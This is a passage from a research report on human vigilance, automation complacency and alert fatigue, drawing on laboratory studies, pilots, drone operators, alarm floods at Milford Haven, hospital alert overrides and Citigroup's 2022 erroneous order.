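One explanation is underload, in which so little happens that the task becomes routine, people withdraw their effort, and their minds wander. A rival explanation is that monitoring is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. A third possibility is that people adjust sensibly to the rarity of signals by reporting fewer doubtful events or giving their attention to something more useful.

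Detection may decline during a vigil because people stop making an effort, in which case the work should feel undemanding, or because they run out of mental resources, in which case it should feel tiring and unpleasant. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested these predictions in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), using questionnaires on workload and stress. They compared an ordinary vigilance task with one designed to encourage mindlessness, in which people pressed a button for every routine event and held back when a signal appeared. Detection declined in both tasks, and people rated both as demanding and stressful.

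This is strong evidence that watchers are not simply idling. It may also explain why the traders in the fieldwork talked about strain and hardly ever about boredom, since watching a screen on which nothing happens can itself be stressful. It is weaker evidence that a resource has run out, because a bored person who has to keep dragging their attention back to a dial would also call the work demanding.

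According to the adjustment account, people often begin a session expecting more signals than there are, so they report too many. Suppose a half-hour contains 12 signals and a participant makes 16 reports, some of them guesses. As the participant learns how rare the signals are, the number of reports gradually falls towards 12. The participant guesses less, but also stops reporting some real signals they are unsure of. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this pattern.

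Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a call does not change how often the pointer makes a double jump. Its effect fits better with a loss of alertness, or with the idea that even a short break restores something. People who get feedback, on the other hand, learn when they have missed a signal, which could easily correct an expectation that has fallen too low. Jumping spiders also respond less as a task goes on, and caffeine reduces the decline. The spiders presumably do not estimate how likely a signal is, so at least part of the decrement may have a simpler biological cause.

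Klein and Feltmate conclude, as Broadbent did decades earlier, that no single theory will explain everything and several causes often operate at once. That seems right, and it makes laboratory results harder to apply to a particular job, since a tired night trader, for example, could be suffering from all of those causes.

### Sharing the watch with a machine

Mackworth's participants had no automated help, but a trader's software usually carries out some of the checks itself, which gives the trader a reason to check less. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people perform worse when they rely on automation in this way.

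In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The proportion it caught stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

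After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation was consistently reliable or consistently unreliable were substantially worse at catching its failures than the people whose automation kept changing in reliability. The comparison was therefore between steady and changing reliability, rather than high and low reliability. People may see little reason to check a machine whose performance never seems to vary.

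People caught the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research and also concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

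The fieldwork left open whether traders who write code while an algorithm runs supervise it better or worse. These experiments suggest that they supervise it worse, although steering a simulated aircraft demands constant responses, whereas a programmer can look up between lines of code. The sessions lasted half an hour, and people in Mackworth's test did best in the first half-hour, so the experiments don't show that a trader with nothing else to do would supervise safely for a whole shift.

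The experiment measured missed failures rather than how often people looked at the gauges, so it is stronger evidence that detection got worse than that people were complacent in the strict sense of checking too rarely.

### Airline pilots who watch

Airline pilots resemble traders more closely than most volunteers do, because they have years of practice supervising reliable automation. Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler put pilots in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator and asked them every couple of minutes what they were thinking about.

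In *Thoughts in flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), 18 pilots flew an arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport and each answered eight of these questions. They could choose between two levels of automation. With the higher level, they reported fewer thoughts about the immediate task (27% of answers, against 50%) and more about planning and other aspects of the flight (56% against 29%), which is the shift designers hope automation will produce. Thoughts unrelated to the flight were about equally common at both levels (18% with the higher level and 21% with the lower).

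Pilots' minds wandered more when things were going well. Off-task thoughts made up 21% of answers when the pilot was meeting the required altitude and speed, and 7% when the pilot was missing them. The share was 25% when neither pilot was operating the automation, and 2% when one of them was. The counts behind these percentages are small (the 7% is two answers out of 28), and the pilots knew someone was evaluating them. Casner and Schooler expect minds to wander more on a real long-haul flight.

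A strategy that makes money every day might affect a trader in the same way, whatever its level of automation. If so, improving the software would not make the trader more attentive, and might make them less so by removing the small difficulties that draw their attention back.

The same researchers studied performance in *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015). Sixteen pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, took the role of "pilot monitoring", who watches while a colleague flies and whose duties include calling out when the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made every callout.

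The pilots showed no sign of a vigilance decrement, doing about as well on the third callout of a flight segment as on the first. A segment lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, so a decline over several hours is still possible, but in the laboratory much of the decline often appears within 15 minutes. These pilots never had a long, unbroken watch. They were talking or operating equipment 22% of the times the experimenter sampled what they were doing.

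Pilots made 82% of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were doing this other work. They did not seem to schedule the work around the callouts, perhaps because a pilot can't easily keep air traffic control waiting.

Casner and Schooler infer that pilots saved their mind-wandering for the gaps between instructions. During an arrival, when one assigned altitude follows another without a pause, pilots made 91% of callouts when they reported on-task thoughts shortly afterwards, and 68% when they reported off-task thoughts. During the approach to the airport, where there are gaps between instructions, the pattern reversed, and pilots made 70% of callouts when they reported on-task thoughts and 92% when they reported off-task thoughts. The 92% is 12 callouts out of 13, so two or three more misses would have erased the reversal, but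 the explanation is plausible.

The finding is also less reassuring for traders than it sounds, because a pilot knows that an altitude callout is coming, while a trader can't predict when a price feed will fail and so can't limit daydreaming to the times when it works. The study shows that experts often forget a scheduled duty when something interrupts them, but it is weaker evidence of how well they detect surprises.

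Casner and Schooler also compared the same pilots in two roles, pilot flying and pilot monitoring. With the highest level of automation, both roles consisted mostly of watching the automation, but the pilots reported off-task thoughts in 41% of answers when they were monitoring and 21% when they were the pilot flying. Being responsible for the flight seems to have helped them keep their minds on it. By analogy, a trader might watch their own algorithm more closely than one somebody else built, and the traders who disliked handing over their algorithms at night may have had good reason.

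### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Mary Cummings and colleagues at MIT studied a task that looks more like a slow day on a trading desk. In a four-hour experiment, people supervised several simulated drones and other unmanned vehicles. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

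Each of the 30 participants had four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software planned the routes and prompted participants to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. There were only four targets to find, with one becoming available each hour. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access. Cameras recorded what they did.

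The task required the operators to act less than 2% of the time, but operators in every group spent about 11% of the time working with the system. The extra time went to work they had made for themselves, such as revising plans that needed no revision or ordering additional searches. Hart concludes that people are uncomfortable with so little to do and create work to hold their attention.

The fieldwork in trading firms attributed the urge to interfere mainly to anxiety. Hart's operators had little to be anxious about, so their behaviour is the best evidence so far that boredom could also lead a trader to adjust an algorithm that is working well. The operators who did more found and destroyed targets faster, and those tasks required human decisions. But their vehicles tracked targets less well. Hart's explanation is that the software did the tracking and worked best when the operator left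 it alone. That is plausible, but these are correlations among 30 people, so they don't prove that the interference caused the worse tracking.

The videos showed people concentrating on the task for 34% of the time, watching it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22%, and not paying attention to it for 44%. Concentration declined over the four hours, yet Mastracchio and colleagues found that reaction times to events generated by the system generally decreased. Someone reading a magazine can apparently still respond promptly to such events, much like the traders who hurried back to their desks when their phones vibrated. This is not evidence that the same person would notice a problem the system had missed.

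The best performer spent most of the session either concentrating on the task or watching it while doing something else. The runner-up was distracted for about a third of the session but scored only 1% lower, returning to the task periodically, just often enough to help the automation when needed. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

The evidence suggests that some people can look away for long periods without doing badly, provided they keep returning to the task. MIT News went further, reporting that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be distracted and compare the results. Across the whole group, Hart found that people who concentrated more tended to perform better, though the relationship was weak (rank correlation = 0.37, p = 0.056). With only four targets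 in four hours, a distracted person could also have scored near the top by luck.

*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) tested whether alerts could help people return their attention to a monitoring task. Participants completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who can concentrate for long periods without them. The habit of returning attention to the task may therefore be worth teaching to some operators but not others.

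### Does the decrement survive outside the laboratory?

One possible objection to Mackworth's clock test is that the laboratory created the problem it measures. Few people at work have to watch one dial for two hours, without moving or speaking, for a result that doesn't matter. Casner and Schooler cite earlier studies of lifeguards and prison guards, whose other duties also often interrupted their watching. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, notes that people who operate several drones have to switch between subtasks with the help of automation, which the standard experiments do not require. People who are more motivated and interested in a task also show less decline in the steadiness of their responses, and a trader has more at stake than a student volunteer.

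Researchers have known about this problem for decades. Klein and Feltmate retell a conversation about it between the vigilance researcher Harry Jerison and the cognitive scientist Don Norman. Signal detection measures need a reasonable number of false alarms, but people in vigilance experiments make very few. Norman suggested changing the task to produce more, but Jerison feared that this would remove what made the task a test of sustained attention. Thomson and colleagues' lures illustrate the trade-off, because they made the measurements more trustworthy but the task less like waiting for something that almost never happens.

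The type of display also matters. In the studies that See and colleagues pooled, only 39 of the 138 conditions used letters, digits or other symbols. In most of the others, people had to notice a slightly brighter light or a slightly louder tone. Judgements about symbols have produced less consistent decrements, so the pooled results may apply less well to traders, whose screens are full of numbers.

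Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. This is probably true, but the sceptic can accept that everybody's attention lapses and still doubt that it gets much worse over two hours of monitoring.

The evidence supports the sceptic's doubts about a decline over time. The pilots showed none over their short segments, and the drone operators responded faster to the system as the hours passed, even though they concentrated less. But attention can be poor without declining. The pilots missed a quarter of their callouts, and their minds wandered from the start of a flight segment, before the aircraft had begun to descend. Casner and Schooler suggest that laboratory volunteers need time to learn how seldom they are needed, whereas experienced pilots already know.

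Signals are also far rarer at work than in the laboratory, where there may be 20 or 30 an hour. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate discuss, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied the share of events that were signals from 2% to 36%, and people detected a smaller proportion of the signals when they were rarer. A serious fault in a trading algorithm might occur once in several months. No experiment lasts long enough to reproduce that, but the result suggests that an experienced trader could start the day already as inattentive as Mackworth's participants were after half an hour.

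## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

People stop responding to alerts mainly because they learn that most alerts need no response. They are often right, because when faults are rare, most alerts are false even if the system that raises them is very accurate. People may also get more alerts than they can read, or may have dismissed so many that they do it without thinking. The evidence comes mostly from laboratories, refineries, power stations and hospitals rather than trading rooms.

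### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a firm's software repeatedly checks its price feeds, and there is a real fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks. An alert fires for 99% of the faults and 2% of the normal checks. In 100,000 checks, it fires for 99 of the 100 faults, but it also produces 1,998 false alerts from the 99,900 normal checks. The trader therefore sees 2,097 alerts, of which 99, or about 1 in 21, are real.

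Statisticians call the share of alerts that are real the positive predictive value:

predictive value = (p × h) ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of checks made when a fault is present (the base rate), h is the share of faults that set off the alert, and f is the share of normal checks that set it off. In the example, the share of alerts that come from a fault is 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01998), or about 4.7%. This figure is easy to confuse with the 99%, which is the share of faults that produce an alert.

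Making a system more reliable makes its alerts less believable, because the base rate of faults falls while false alarms continue. If the firm's engineers fix half the causes of feed faults but don't change the alert, only about 1 alert in 41 will be real.

The firm can reduce false alerts by making the alert harder to trigger, for example by waiting until a price has been frozen for ten seconds instead of five. But it will then miss more faults. The table shows this trade-off for 100,000 checks, with the software's d′ held at about 4.4. It is based on the same signal detection theory that researchers apply to human watchers.

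| Threshold | Faults missed, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very sensitive | About 0.1 | 9,990 | 1 in 101 |
| As in the example | 1 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
| Strict | 10 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Very strict | 25 | 10 | About 7 in 8 |

A missed fault can cost millions and a false alert wastes a few seconds, so a designer has good reason to choose a sensitive setting, provided the trader keeps responding. If the trader dismisses half the alerts at the 1-in-21 setting without looking, the firm will act on only about 50 of the 100 faults. It would act on 75 with the very strict setting and a trader who took every alert seriously.

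A better test can reduce both false alarms and misses. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes how engineers combine time delays, filters and dead-bands to balance the two. With a dead-band, a reading must return well inside its normal range before the alarm can clear and sound again.

Real alarm systems can be nearly as bad as the invented example. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1983 finding that operators acted after only 7% of alarms. The other 93% weren't necessarily false, since an operator may learn something useful from an alarm without having to act.

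Operators also disagree about which alarms are useful. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, had qualified plant operators deal with simulated faults and sort each alarm into one of five categories, from needing action to being a nuisance. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.175 among 13 operators in one exercise and 0.196 among six operators in another. Eleven of the 13 said one alarm needed action, while another called it a nuisance. So if a trading firm asks its staff which alerts were useful, the answer will depend partly on which staff it asks.

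### How responses decline

The simplest explanation is that people learn from experience what an alert usually means. A trader who has seen thirty-nine stale-price warnings clear by themselves will reasonably expect the fortieth to do the same. Organisations can build this expectation into their procedures. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected, risk reduction* gives the example of the first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996. The operators' defined response to a fire alarm began with checking that the alarm wasn't false. This contributed to a significant delay in telling the train driver about the fire, and the official report recommended removing the step.

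People who distrust an alert may still respond to it some of the time. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter. The rest responded to nearly all or nearly none.

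Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone responds to 25 at random. On average, they will catch about 6 true alarms, miss 19 and respond to 19 false ones, making about 38 errors. Ignoring every alarm would produce 25 errors. If missing a true alarm is much worse than responding to a false one, it is better to respond to all 100. Matching makes more sense when people can use other information, such as a second price feed, to pick the alarms that deserve a response.

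Experienced professionals may leave alerts unanswered because the alerts are false or because they have already dealt with the problem. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts from actual air traffic control, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they neglected true alerts or responded to them more slowly. The controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

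This is some of the best evidence that false alerts don't always make people careless. But the controllers were already watching the aircraft, and more than half of their alerts were real. A trader who is writing code when a feed alert appears has less independent information, and such alerts may be real only 1 time in 21.

Habituation is a more basic process, in which the brain responds less to a repeated stimulus. Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and further with more repetitions. Two viewings are hardly enough to learn that a warning is unreliable, so habituation probably doesn't depend on distrust. Warnings that changed their appearance produced less habituation.

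People may stop noticing sounds in a similar way. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, cites an alarm that sounded 921 times in a week, or about once every 11 minutes. HPOG also discusses the 1998 explosions at the Longford gas plant in Australia, which killed two people. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. Traders may stop noticing their steam-engine and doorbell alerts for the same reason.

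Habitual clicking affects how traders respond to an alert rather than how they perceive it. Suppose a trader enters large orders all day and a soft block appears on most of them. At first the trader reads the warning, decides that the order is correct and clicks "confirm". After a few hundred orders, the click may just be the last step in entering an order. The trader may then confirm a mistyped order before noticing that this warning gives a different number. ESMA suggests making traders retype an order's details, which makes sense as a way to break this habit, although people can also learn to retype without thinking.

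Overload can stop people from responding even when they trust every alert. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments by Louisiana State University. In the first, students using a simulated pipeline responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but were significantly slower at twenty. In the second, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest.

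At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds. An operator who needs 26 seconds for each will fall behind, and the professionals started to build up a queue. They kept up with the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones. These operators had nothing else to do, so a trader who is also programming or talking to a client would probably fall behind at a lower alarm rate.

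In the experiment that Stanton reports, how often alarms arrived affected how well people detected the important ones, but the share that were important did not. This suggests that the volume of alerts can do harm by itself, even at a firm where most alerts are real. The result doesn't rule out distrust of the alerts as a cause, because distrust may take longer to develop than an experiment lasts.

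The timing and type of missed alerts give some clue to the cause. Overload should pass soon after a burst of alerts ends, while distrust should last into the next day. A trader who distrusts feed alerts may still answer position-limit alerts promptly, but one who clicks from habit is likely to dismiss any alert that looks like the familiar ones. These are predictions based on the mechanisms, and a firm could check them in its own logs.

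### Compliance and reliance

An alert system influences people even when it is silent. Researchers call it compliance when people act on an alert, and reliance when they stay relaxed while none is sounding. Borch and colleagues met traders away from their desks who did both. They relied on a phone app while they were out and complied by hurrying back when it vibrated.

False alerts should reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert often doesn't mean there is a fault. Reliance should fall when the system misses faults, because people learn that a fault can occur without an alert. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) tested these predictions in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automatic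 alert.

People handled system failures worse when the alert was prone to false alarms, as one would expect if they were slow to believe it. When it was prone to missing failures, they did worse on their other tasks, presumably because they took time away from flying and searching to check the gauges themselves. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

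A later experiment, reported in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), complicated this conclusion. In it, 32 students steered a cursor while an automatic aid monitored a system. An aid that often missed failures seemed to affect only reliance, but one that often gave false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more. The false alarms were easy to notice, so the students may have concluded that the aid was generally poor.

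Traders have little reason to respond to false alerts by checking the feeds for themselves, though it is possible that some do, which would be a benefit. In the example with 100,000 checks, the alert stays silent 97,903 times and misses a fault only once. Silence is therefore excellent evidence that the feed has none of the faults the alert covers, while the sound is poor evidence of a fault. A trader who responds sensibly to these odds will relax during silence and be sceptical when the alert sounds.

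The trader may extend this trust to faults that the software doesn't check for. If nobody wrote a test for a feed that sends plausible but wrong prices, the absence of other alerts isn't evidence that the prices are right. Flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that this risk is greatest when people are busy with other tasks.

### Alarm floods

Process industries, such as oil refining, chemicals and electricity generation, have spent longer than trading firms working out how many alerts a person can handle. Their guidance comes mainly from three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999 and released in a fourth edition in 2024. ISA 18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is an international standard.

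The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), in guidance that draws on EEMUA 191 and ISA 18.2, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. This lower threshold prevents a rate that hovers around ten from being counted as several separate floods.

All three documents set alarm targets per operator, because two people can handle a given number of alarms more easily than one. The table combines the figures from Chemical Processing and IChemE (2021).

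| Guidance | Normal operation | After an upset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EEMUA 191 | Fewer than 1 alarm per ten minutes; 2 is manageable and 5 is probably too demanding | Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes; more than 20 is hard to cope with |
| ISA 18.2 | 1 to 2 per ten minutes | Fewer than 10 in any ten minutes |
| IEC 62682 | About 1 per ten minutes | Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes |

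Targets like these rest largely on the practical experience of the committee members who wrote them, according to an article hosted by the control-systems company Emerson. Chemical Processing acknowledges that the Louisiana experiments suggest the targets are conservative, since response times did not worsen at ten alarms in ten minutes. But a margin seems reasonable when operators have other work and plants must run for years rather than an hour.

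Averages can also hide floods of alarms. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the example of a system that averages 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 every ten minutes. This is within the target, but all 138 could come within fifteen minutes. An average would also hide the flood at a trading desk that gets three warnings on most days and several hundred on the day someone mistypes an order, such as the 711 that Citigroup's trader faced in May 2022.

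The targets also don't account for how many alarms are real. *From Alarms to Probabilities* points out that the standards rank alarms by their consequences and urgency, as judged when the system is designed, rather than by the measured probability of a fault. An operator could receive one alarm every ten minutes, exactly on target, and still learn to ignore them because nearly all are false.

The best-known evidence on how plants perform is a survey by Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In *Alarming performance*, Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) warn that poor alarm systems can cause operators to miss critical events, and that this contributed to several major accidents. The BP engineer Campbell Brown (1997) summarised the interim results in *Synopsis*. Bransby and Jenkinson had visited four refineries, five chemical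 plants, three power stations, a pharmaceutical plant, a gas terminal and three engineering headquarters.

Some sites averaged more than five alarms every ten minutes, above the rate that EEMUA later called too demanding. Many alarms were repeats, came from out-of-service equipment, or had little operational importance. Operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly", acknowledging them without finding out what they were. The survey is direct evidence that professionals do this, but it doesn't show how often, and the sites weren't a random sample.

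However, operators don't always welcome fewer alarms. At the same 1997 conference, a speaker from the Sizewell B nuclear power station described an average of 730 alarms a day that needed attention, or about one every two minutes. Another 5,970 a day only gave information. The operators were used to a high level of activity and resisted reductions. Perhaps they valued the alarms as a continuous source of information about the plant, much as Seyfert's traders may have valued the noise of their algorithms.

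Bransby and Jenkinson illustrated an alarm flood with an invented operator named Reg, whose story Foord reprints. The plant is fictional, but Reg's behaviour is based on incidents reported to the survey and one plant shutdown the researchers observed. When a reactor shuts down, Reg receives more than 30 alarms a minute for 20 minutes. He keeps silencing the horn but never looks at the alarm list because he is busy trying to save the rest of the plant.

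Half an hour later, Reg finds eight pages of alarms, over half of them high priority, and skims them. He misses one on the fifth page that warns of a high level in a tank, and gas from the plant later explodes. Reg still cares about alarms, but he ignores them while he is busy because the list is useless then, and he reads it badly afterwards because it is too long.

Operators who get too many alarms have few good options. Foord says they press "acknowledge all", put a sock in the alarm horn or find some other way to suppress the noise. Almost all the organisations that Foord and others asked said they had too many alarms, and almost none said they trained operators in what to do about it.

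### The Milford Haven explosion

The accident that drew the most attention to alarm floods happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm shortly before 9am started a fire in one unit and disturbed the others. Staff shut down most of the plant but tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

A valve at the bottom of a distillation column was shut, although the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid could enter the column but couldn't leave, so it overflowed into the system that carries waste gas to the flare. At about 1.20pm a pipe there broke and released some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and many more might have been on the site if it had not been a Sunday.

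HSE's web page *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes "a barrage of alarms for five hours" before the explosion. The official investigation found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The fastest average among the professionals in the Louisiana experiments was 19 seconds per alarm. At that rate, two operators sharing the work would have needed about 44 minutes.

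The priorities gave the operators at Milford Haven little help in choosing which alarms to deal with first, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were high priority, although many only gave information. EEMUA 191 now recommends that about 5% of alarms be high priority. Foord describes a similar problem on a Mediterranean gas platform, where 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority.

The flood of alarms was one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and screens that didn't give operators an overview of the process. The operators also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With a better overview, they might have noticed that liquid was entering the column but not leaving it, even without reading any alarms.

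Milford Haven is therefore strong evidence that a flood of alarms can make them useless. It says little about alert fatigue, because almost nobody could keep up with 275 alarms in 11 minutes. The comparison is relevant to traders because trading algorithms can produce bursts of alerts at least as fast. However, a trader's kill switch can act within seconds, while shutting down a catalytic cracker takes much longer.

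### When an override is not an error

Hospitals have an equivalent of the trader's soft block. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it, and the doctor can usually override the warning. Van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

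These numbers may be less alarming than they look, because a doctor can be right to override a warning that is technically correct. For example, the patient may have taken two interacting drugs together safely for years, with regular blood tests, or an "allergy" in the patient's record may have been only an upset stomach long ago.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2014) reports that doctors overrode 53% of more than 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides.

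More alerts also seem to make doctors less willing to accept each one. Ancker, Edwards, Nosal and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders often have complicated conditions that make standard advice less suitable, which may explain part of the fall.

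Override rates for soft blocks are also hard to interpret. If a desk's soft block is set at $20m and a client really wants to buy $30m of shares, the trader should override it. A desk that handles many such orders may have a very high override rate without any alert fatigue, while a desk with a low rate may be letting through the few orders it should have stopped. To learn whether the overrides were justified, a firm would have to review a sample of them, as Nanji and colleagues did.

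## What happened when warnings were missed or dismissed?

In three well-documented trading accidents, nobody acted on computer warnings that appeared before the losses began. At Citigroup in London, a trader overrode hundreds of warnings in May 2022. At Knight Capital, an American broker, staff did nothing about 97 automated emails in August 2012. At Mizuho Securities in Tokyo, an employee sent an order in December 2005 despite a warning about its price.

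An ignored warning doesn't prove alert fatigue, and none of the official records on these three cases shows that earlier needless alerts had dulled the person's response. Alert fatigue is plausible for the Citigroup trader, possible at Mizuho and little more than an assumption at Knight. The best evidence of it comes from a much smaller incident at Citigroup in 2020.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

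On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, Citigroup received a request to sell a large quantity of futures on a world share index. A trader planned to offset part of the firm's resulting risk by selling $58m of European shares. A tool traders could use to build baskets of shares wasn't working, so the trader typed the order straight into the order management system.

The system had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444bn.

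The trader checked the size of the order, but a second fault made the check useless. One field on the screen was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by a benchmark price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The timeline combines the notices that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA published after separate investigations.

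| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors orders from Citigroup's own traders hands over to another desk because of scheduled leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings. The trader overrides the soft blocks, then accepts a second pop-up that gives the total as about $196bn |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts work on 284 orders worth $189bn. Within six seconds, the monitoring screen receives an alert for each one |
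| By 09:02 | An index of European shares is just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader looks at a risk system and sees the wrong position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts, with $1.4bn already sold |
| 09:31 | A risk-control team emails the desk that is covering the monitoring |
| About 13:30 | The team has received no reply and follows up |

The first pop-up listed 711 warnings but displayed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through about 40 screens. It offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader could press either one without scrolling. The pop-up appeared at 08:56 and the orders reached the algorithm by 08:56:40, so the trader spent well under a minute on both pop-ups. Reading the 711 warnings at one second per line would have taken almost 12 minutes.

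The most useful warning was also broken. The desk had a soft block on any basket worth more than $100m in total, and this order triggered it. But without price data the software couldn't calculate the total, so the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("Wave notional" is the total value of the basket). According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see it.

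The FCA and the PRA count the hard blocks differently. The FCA refers to two because it counts types of limit, one on single orders worth more than $2bn and the other on single orders for more than 200 million shares. The PRA counts messages, and says that 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks. Together the limits stopped 58 orders worth $248bn in total, out of 349. If each breach produced one message, seven of those orders must have broken both limits, which would account for the 65. Neither regulator says this, but it is the simplest way to reconcile the figures.

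### Had the trader learned to ignore the pop-up?

The number of warnings can't be the whole explanation, because the trader didn't need to read all of them. Most of the soft-block warnings concerned single orders worth more than $50m or very large compared with normal trading in the share. The average order in the basket the trader meant to create would have been worth about $166,000, so a single line about a $50m order should have been enough to show that something had gone badly wrong. The regulators don't list the first 18 lines, but at least one was probably of this kind.

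It is even harder to blame an excess of warnings for the trader's response to the second pop-up. This pop-up was headed "Final Trade Confirmation" and gave the number of orders, 291, and their total value, roughly $196bn. The trader clicked "OK" even though the value was more than 3,000 times too large and could be seen without scrolling through hundreds of lines.

False reassurance may explain both clicks. The trader had just looked at a field that seemed to confirm the order, and people who are sure an order is right have little reason to study the next box. This would be closer to automation bias than alert fatigue, since the trader relied on one of the system's outputs and ignored others that contradicted it.

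Habit is the other likely explanation, and the PRA describes an earlier incident that supports it. In November 2020, a client sold a $12.5m basket of shares to the same trading desk. When a trader there created an offsetting basket, a pop-up warned that some orders would have price limits. The trader closed it and sent the orders. The warning was correct, because a software update had mistakenly applied limits meant for clients' orders to the firm's own trades. The trader became suspicious only when the orders were slow to execute, and removed the limit after talking to a colleague. The loss was minor.

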